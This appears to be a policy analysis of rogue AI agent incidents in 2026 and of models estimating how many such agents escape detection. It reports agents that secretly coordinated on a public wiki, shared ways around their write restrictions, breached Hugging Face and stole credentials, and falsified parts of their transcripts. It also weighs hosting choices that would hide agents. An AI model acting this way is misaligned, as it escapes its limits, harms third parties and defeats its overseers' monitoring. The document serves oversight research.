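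After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and their colleagues began looking for other AI agents on the internet. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) explains that they asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of website agents might be able to post on, then checked its suggestions with a script. This led them to DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

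collusion.wiki's September 4 report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes about 18,000 posts by agents working on timed research questions. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, yet they used a wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The first post appeared on May 24. Activity rose sharply on June 16 and stopped almost completely on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

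Anyone could have read the posts during those weeks, and a moderator started deleting them on June 2, apparently as spam. On June 19 an agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that the activity came to light only about three months after it started, when the researchers went looking for it.

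The agents made themselves fairly easy to identify. They signed their posts with about 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that about half of the accounts used names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The wiki's public logs also contained the addresses the agents connected from. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

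None of this proved that the agents were OpenAI's, since anyone can choose a name that mentions OpenAI, and Azure has many other customers. The case became much stronger when the researchers noticed that addresses related to OpenAI had visited the wiki on June 21, the day before the agents stopped. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. But the researchers never had access to the agents' reasoning, and couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

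Other people soon found more sites by searching for the agents' odd names and the phrases they often used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who linked at least 14 websites to likely agent activity. Most of the finds were small, and the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents requested a Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. A public statistics page recorded the requests, including database queries that the agents had put in them.

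Von Arx's group eventually counted credible signs of agents on 23 previously unreported sites. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx said in a news report carried by Euronext. All these searches could find only agents that wrote in public, in a recognisable style, on sites that kept what they wrote. They would have missed agents that only read pages or left messages on private servers.

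### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had better evidence than the wiki researchers, because the agents had attacked its own systems. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal networks over a weekend in July. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, connected the signs of an intrusion. Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

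In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and seemed to be based on software for security research. The company could recognise agents from the evidence it had, but it didn't know which model they used or who was behind them.

OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies made the connection. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators traced it to an account the agents had been using at an outside storage service, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in the files there.

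Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. During its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

The match depended on both companies having records and being willing to compare them. OpenAI had missed earlier chances, including on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted its staff to suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test and they decided the test didn't need to stop.

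### The same incidents on an uncooperative host

If the agents had run on a bulletproof host or on servers in a non-cooperating jurisdiction, outsiders would still have had much of the evidence that the agents existed, but little of the evidence about where the agents came from, how many there were, and why they acted as they did.

| Evidence | Who had it | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|
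| Posts on DSEWiki | Anyone | Nothing |
| Names that mentioned OpenAI | Anyone | The names would remain, but OpenAI might be unable to confirm them |
| Addresses of the agents' servers | DSEWiki's public logs | They would point to the host, or to a relay |
| Log of 17,000 events | Hugging Face | Nothing |
| Matching credentials and storage account | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face would have nobody to compare its half with, though the storage company might help |
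| Agents' internal messages and reasoning | OpenAI | Out of reach, unless the company serving the model kept records |

The addresses might have been more useful for noticing the activity. Traffic from Azure is ordinary, so it gives a site owner little reason for concern. Thousands of edits from a network known for malware would have looked more suspicious, and some sites would have blocked them automatically. But the investigation would probably have stopped at the host, or at a relay that hid it.

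The company serving the agents' model could still have detected them by searching their prompts for the stolen credentials, unless the agents had used an open-weight model on the host's own processors.

Stopping the agents would also have been harder. OpenAI could end its tests, shut down the models and disable the internal message board. Hugging Face could remove the intruders from its own systems and replace the stolen credentials, but it could not switch off agents running elsewhere. If the agents had been on a bulletproof host, Hugging Face would have had to persuade the host's carriers to disconnect the host, or wait for police to seize the machines.

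If OpenAI had not cooperated, the biggest gap in outsiders' knowledge would have been how many agents were involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's internal system, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR could establish this only because OpenAI gave it the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Even then, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Hugging Face's own log recorded thousands of actions from a changing set of short-lived machines, but nothing in its disclosure indicates whether ten agents or a thousand were responsible.

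## Estimating the share of agent activity that goes unseen

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that policymakers still lack an empirical basis for assessing the threat from hacking agents. Nobody can count unseen agents directly, so any estimate has to combine guesses about where agents run with guesses about who would notice them there. Measurements can now replace some of those guesses, but not the most important one.

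### What to count

Suppose 1,000 agents are running and cooperative observers see only 900 of them. The hidden 100 make up 10% of the activity by number of agents. If they use small models that need a tenth as much computing power as the others, they account for about 1% of the computing power. If they are also five times as busy, they carry out 36% of the actions. If ten of the 1,000 agents steal equal amounts of money and eight of those ten are hidden, hidden agents cause 80% of the harm.

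These figures all describe the same agents. A regulator of AI chips might care most about computing power, and a bank about theft. Someone worried about agents copying themselves needs the number of agents.

Even that number depends on how people count. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked Hajime, a network of hijacked household devices, for eight months. It recorded 2.1 million device identifiers and about 880,000 IP addresses, but only about 14,300 hijacked machines on an average day. The totals were higher because a device got a new identifier when it restarted and a new address when its internet provider reassigned one. Agents are even harder to count, because one agent can start dozens of short-lived helpers or continue its work on another machine from saved notes.

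The choice of population can matter more than the unit. If a million business agents and 1,000 rogue agents are running, and only the rogue agents are hidden, the hidden share is 0.1% of all agents but 100% of rogue agents. The estimates below cover agents that are rogue or work for criminals, and count how many are running at one time.

### A model of the unseen share

The model sorts hosts into types and needs three numbers for each type:

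- *w* is the share of all the agents that run on hosts of that type.
- *h* is the chance that the host sees an agent and reports it.
- *o* is the chance that an outsider does so, such as a site the agent visits, the owner of a decoy, or the company serving its model.

An agent goes unseen only if both the host and the outsiders fail to see and report it, so:

unseen share = sum over host types of *w* × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *o*)

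The two cases below use invented inputs. Cooperative cloud providers see and report 80% of the agents they run, hosts in non-cooperating jurisdictions 5%, and bulletproof hosts none. Outsiders notice 30% of agents at each type of host. In one case agents run wherever it is convenient, and in the other the agents or their operators choose hosts where they are less likely to be detected.

| Host type | *h* | Agents there, if they don't seek cover | Unseen | Agents there, if they seek cover | Unseen |
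|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative clouds | 0.8 | 90% | 12.6% | 40% | 5.6% |
| Non-cooperating jurisdictions | 0.05 | 8% | 5.3% | 35% | 23.3% |
| Bulletproof hosts | 0 | 2% | 1.4% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 19.3% | 100% | 46.4% |

When agents don't seek cover, about two-thirds of the unseen ones are on cooperative clouds. These clouds miss only a fifth of their agents, but they have many more agents than the other two types of host. When agents do seek cover, about seven-eighths of the unseen ones are on those other two types.

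In the model, uncooperative hosts can't hide more agents than they run, so they can hide at most 10% of all agents in one case and 60% in the other, however bad everyone else is at noticing them.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better information or better monitoring would make the most difference.

| Change | Unseen, if agents don't seek cover | Unseen, if agents seek cover |
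|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 46% |
| Cooperative clouds report 50% of agents instead of 80% | 38% | 55% |
| Cooperative clouds report 95% | 10% | 42% |
| Outsiders notice 10% instead of 30% | 25% | 60% |
| Outsiders notice 50% | 14% | 33% |
| Non-cooperating jurisdictions report 50% instead of 5% | 17% | 35% |

If agents don't seek out hosts that will hide them, the unseen share depends most on monitoring by ordinary cloud companies. A diplomatic breakthrough that led hosts in China and Russia to report half of their agents would reduce the unseen share by only about two percentage points. Modestly better monitoring by Western cloud companies would reduce it more.

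If agents do seek cover, outsiders matter most because only they can report agents on a bulletproof host. Cooperation from other governments would also help a lot. Near-perfect monitoring by Western clouds would barely change how much activity goes unseen.

The largest difference in the table is between its two columns. Changing how agents are spread from one column to the other more than doubles the unseen share, even with no change in how well anyone monitors them.

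### When hosts and outsiders miss the same agents

If hosts and outsiders miss agents independently, the chance that both miss an agent is the product of their separate chances of missing it. The calculation is correct only if outsiders are just as likely to notice an agent the host has missed as one it has caught.

Detection by hosts and detection by outsiders probably aren't independent. Suppose half the agents on cooperative clouds are careless and half are careful. Hosts report all the careless agents and 60% of the careful ones, while outsiders notice 60% of the careless agents and none of the careful ones. Overall, hosts report 80% of agents and outsiders notice 30%, but both miss 20%, compared with 14% if detection were independent.

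Complaints have a similar effect. Hosts often learn of problems from outside reports, so many of the agents they catch are ones that outsiders have already noticed.

If hosts and outsiders notice as many of the same agents as possible, the unseen share rises from 19% to 25% when agents don't seek cover, and from 46% to 50% when they do. If they notice as few of the same agents as possible, the share falls to 7% and 40%, respectively. The assumed overlap matters most for cooperative clouds, because bulletproof hosts report nothing, which leaves no overlap to estimate.

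### Estimating hidden hosts from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the size of a population that nobody can count in full. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for lists of hosts. Suppose one security company lists 200 bulletproof hosts, another lists 150, and 30 hosts are on both lists. The first company has found 30 of the second company's 150 hosts, or 20%. If it has found 20% of all hosts, there are 1,000 in total:

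estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists together name 320 different hosts, so 680 are on neither. A variant called the Chapman estimator, which avoids dividing by zero when the lists have no hosts in common, gives a total of 978. Its usual 95% interval is roughly 700 to 1,260, so chance alone leaves a lot of uncertainty even if every assumption holds.

Weaver (2010), in *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation*, explains that simple versions of the method assume that the population doesn't change between counts, that observers can see individuals directly, and that each individual is equally likely to be caught. Bulletproof hosts violate all three assumptions. They open, close and change their names. Observers mostly see addresses, and a host full of spammers is much easier to find than a quiet one.

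If both companies tend to find the same conspicuous hosts, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. With 60 shared hosts instead of 30, the estimate would be 500. If one company looks for phishing and the other for malware, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. With 10 shared hosts, it would be 3,000.

The volunteers who searched for agents on public websites in September 2026 were following the same clues, so their lists would overlap too much to give a reliable total.

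### Hosts that neither list could contain

Suppose there are another 5,000 hosts whose customers run only quiet agents. Both companies build their lists from reports of spam and malware, so neither could list these hosts. The lists still contain 200 and 150 hosts and share 30, so the estimate is still 1,000, but the true total is 6,000.

Capture-recapture estimates how many hosts the lists missed by chance. It can't account for hosts that had no chance of being listed, which are the ones most likely to be with bulletproof providers or in non-cooperating jurisdictions.

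Real abuse data has the same problem. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) compared eight lists of abuse from 2014 for a study of Dutch hosting, counting each pair of a domain and the IP address it pointed to. A list of takedown requests from the Dutch police had 1,347 pairs, a list from a child abuse hotline had 725, and 124 pairs were on both. Capture-recapture on these two lists gives an estimated total of about 7,900 pairs. But the eight lists together contained at least 31,884 different pairs, because most of the others covered phishing and malware that the police and the hotline did not list.

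In that study, the other six lists exposed the error. For quiet AI agents, there may be no other list.

### How these methods have performed

In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins applied capture-recapture to two major lists of phishing sites. The lists seemed to favour certain kinds of phishing, so the researchers estimated the number of address blocks instead of individual sites, and grouped similar attempts into scams. This reduced the bias, but nobody has a complete list of phishing sites to check the result against.

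*Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) examined the harder problem of whether someone who controls part of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, could estimate how many people regularly visit a particular site. The method counted the relays visitors used to enter the network. Its estimates were reasonable for small groups of visitors but far off when the group made up 1% of all Tor users. One likely reason is that several users can share an entry relay, just as several agents can share an address.

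Botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, allow better checks because some have identifiers that researchers can compare with an estimate. In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, Böck, Levin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that counting daily addresses overstated the size of the Torpig botnet by 36.5%. Their own method corrects for how often each internet provider reassigns addresses. If a provider reassigns them every 24 hours, for example, one machine may appear under seven addresses in a week. Over 28 days, they estimate, their method was 52% more accurate than the best earlier methods for the Hajime botnet and 69% more accurate for Mirai. But it can't count machines whose addresses nobody recorded.

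Weaver's work on the Conficker botnet shows what observers need to estimate *o* well. Security companies and news outlets put the botnet at 9 million to 15 million machines in January 2009. Machines infected with one version contacted random internet addresses in a pattern that researchers had decoded. In a laboratory test, an infected machine settled at contacting about 200 addresses every five minutes. An observer watching 0.15% of the internet's addresses would expect 3.6 contacts an hour from such a machine, and would have only about a 3% chance of missing it in a given hour.

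That calculation works because every infected machine ran the same program. AI agents have different tasks and can change their behaviour, so observers don't know how often they should expect to see a given agent.

Herley's *Estimating the Amount of Script-generated Traffic in a Mixture* describes a way to find the minimum share of a site's traffic that is automated, without using lists. The method assumes that two features of human traffic, such as country and time of day, are unrelated. Suppose 60% of a site's human visitors come from Germany and 40% from Austria at every hour. If 900 German and 100 Austrian visitors arrive one night, then even if all the Austrian visitors are human, at most 150 of the German ones can be, so at least 750 must be bots. The method doesn't distinguish agents from ordinary scripts, and it covers only traffic that reaches the site.

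### Biases in abuse data

Abuse lists, the obvious source for real values of *w* and *o*, mostly reflect where people were looking. In Noroozian and Korczyński's Dutch data, 93% of the domain and address pairs were on only one of the eight lists, as were 71% of the addresses. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found even less agreement between two leading companies that sell information about hackers. Their lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% for 22 groups that both companies tracked.

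Taken at face value, that overlap would mean each company had found only a few percent of these groups' addresses, domains and files. The true share could be higher, because the companies may watch different victims. Either way, a host or agent missing from one company's list may well be known to somebody else.

Counts of abuse are also a poor guide to how agents are spread across hosts. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues found in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2017) that structural factors such as size and type of business explained 84% of the variation in phishing counts across 45,358 hosting companies. A large host has more phishing mainly because it has more customers. If a country's hosts appear often in reports about agents, the country may simply have many servers.

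Location can also distort the counts. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020) found in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds* that many free lists were biased towards certain countries. A country could look clean because few contributors there were reporting.

*Security Reputation Metrics* (Korczyński and Noroozian, 2023) adds that the companies behind many lists don't explain how they collect their data, and that criminals can coordinate to manipulate the resulting scores. Bulletproof hosts have a direct interest in manipulating them.

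### Replacing the invented inputs

No census of agents exists, so *w* must be estimated from indirect evidence. For agents that don't seek cover, computing power is a reasonable substitute, and China has about 10% to 14% of the world's AI computing power. If non-cooperating jurisdictions host 12% of these agents and bulletproof hosts keep the guessed 2%, cooperative clouds host the other 86%. Agents that seek cover have no comparable evidence, so their 40/35/25 spread remains a guess.

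The figure of 80% for cooperative clouds looks optimistic. The legitimate companies behind MaxiDed cut off only about 19% of its servers early, even though many of its customers were openly abusive. A company can also cut off a server without reporting it to anyone tracking agents. So *h* could be 0.2 or lower for companies that mostly wait for complaints.

Some evidence suggests that *h* could be much higher. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that no agent in its collection had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if companies had applied it. METR's Hugging Face investigation weakens this evidence a little, because agents there had falsified small parts of some transcripts. Companies may also not report what they find, and collusion.wiki argues that OpenAI noticed its agents on the German wiki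 and said nothing. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 for *h* covers both possibilities.

Abuse lists flagged no more than about one in seven of MaxiDed's addresses in any year, which is the nearest direct measurement for outsiders. Agents that send no spam would appear on these lists less often. But an agent that uses a Western company's model sends that company every prompt, which could raise *o* well above the share the lists flagged. A range of 0.05 to 0.5 seems fair, although the upper end requires AI companies to search for such agents routinely.

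The value of *o* also depends on how long outsiders have to detect the activity. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion a week after it began. The activity on the German wiki became public after 103 days. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents using urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes the results, to get around limits on their internet access. The paper reports clear evidence of this from March 6, 201 days before publication, and similar activity as late as the week before publication.

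Outsiders noticed one of these three cases within 30 days. Even that rate overstates their success, because the sample can't include cases that nobody found.

There are similar delays in reporting ordinary hacking. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) searched a year of records from government networks for addresses, domains and files that two leading companies had linked to hackers. By the time the companies told their customers, the attackers had already stopped using 81% of the ones that appeared in the records. These delays matter less for counting past activity than for stopping agents that are still running.

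The model gives the following results for the ranges of *h* and *o*. The low figures are for cooperative clouds reporting 80% of agents and outsiders noticing 50%, and the high figures are for 20% and 5%.

| | All unseen agents, as a share of the total | Unseen agents on uncooperative hosts, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents don't seek cover (86/12/2) | 15–78% | 7–13% |
| Agents seek cover (40/35/25) | 33–86% | 29–55% |

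These are limits under stated assumptions, not statistical confidence intervals. For now, the upper half of each range seems more likely, because the low figures hold only if cloud and AI companies systematically look for agents and report them. The companies' record in 2026 suggests few do so reliably.

Within each row, the share that uncooperative hosts hide is much less uncertain than the total unseen share, because it doesn't depend on what happens at Western clouds. Most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing which row applies.

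Researchers could measure *h* and *o* by running harmless test agents on different kinds of host and recording how many are reported. The test agents would have to behave like the agents people worry about, but keeping them harmless limits how realistic they can be. As a cheaper first step, Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that people who already run decoys begin collecting data on agents. Neither approach would reveal *w*, because test agents run wherever the researchers put them.

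### Reasons to expect a small hidden share

The strongest models need hardware that is scarce outside the companies most able to watch agents, so agents that rely on those models have few places to hide. This argument is weaker for agents that borrow computing power. Symantec's decoy caught one trying to do so. The argument probably applies better to the most capable agents than to agents in general.

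An agent also has to contact other people's systems to achieve anything, and each contact could expose it. If each visit to a site had an independent one in 1,000 chance of exposing the agent, the chance of exposure would be 63% after 1,000 visits and more than 99% after 5,000, so busy agents would be hard to hide for long. But the visits are probably not independent, because an agent that looks like an ordinary script to one site is likely to look like one to others. Busy agents could therefore stay hidden for longer than these figures imply.

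METR judges that the agents in its documented incidents were far from able to set up a rogue deployment that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. This is good evidence about those agents, but 18 of the incidents came from METR's own tests, and the collection can't include agents that stayed hidden. It is also weaker evidence about agents that criminals set up and maintain.

Decoys have caught few agents relative to other visitors. *Hunting for AI hackers*, an early report from one decoy project, described agents as a tiny fraction of hacking activity. That result is old for this field, and it doesn't show what share of agents is hidden, since most could go unseen even if there are few of them.

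### Reasons to expect a large hidden share

Shutting down visible agents raises the unseen share of those that remain. Suppose 19% of agents are unseen and observers shut down half of the visible ones every month. After three months, if no new agents appear, about two-thirds of the survivors are unseen, even though none has moved or improved. The total number of agents has fallen by about 70%, so a rising unseen share can be a sign of success. But if the survivors can copy themselves, the next generation will come mostly from unseen agents.

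Dan Hendrycks makes a broader version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he expects uncooperative AIs to spread better than cooperative ones. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats this as an open question, and its central estimate gives neither group an advantage. Cooperative agents benefit from things like paying customers, legal hosting and access to the best models. Selection also requires time and copying, and no rogue population is known to have gone through many generations outside a test.

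If agents were multiplying, the unseen population could grow several times over before slow requests for data produced any records.

Agents can also spread their work so widely that nobody sees enough of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that attackers already divide attacks among several models and companies, each of which might see only a harmless-looking part. They also warn of attacks that run on open-weight models and private hardware, out of reach of any AI company or cloud host. In the model, this lowers both *h* and *o*, and could do so even if every Western company cooperated fully.

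According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR argued in its 2024 analysis of rogue replication that agents as skilled as cybersecurity experts could run hidden clusters of processors that authorities would find impractical to locate and shut down. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about whether agents with only the minimum abilities would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100s. A cluster that large would need a lot of electricity and many suppliers, so someone would probably notice it, but they might not realise that agents were running it. A few dozen processors spread over several hosts would be much easier to overlook.

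*We need a lot more rogue agent honeypots* raises the possibility that an independent rogue agent is already running and gathering resources without anyone knowing. Its author thinks this is unlikely but says nobody really knows. The lack of a confirmed case fits that view, but it would also be unsurprising if several such agents existed and outsiders noticed only one in 20.
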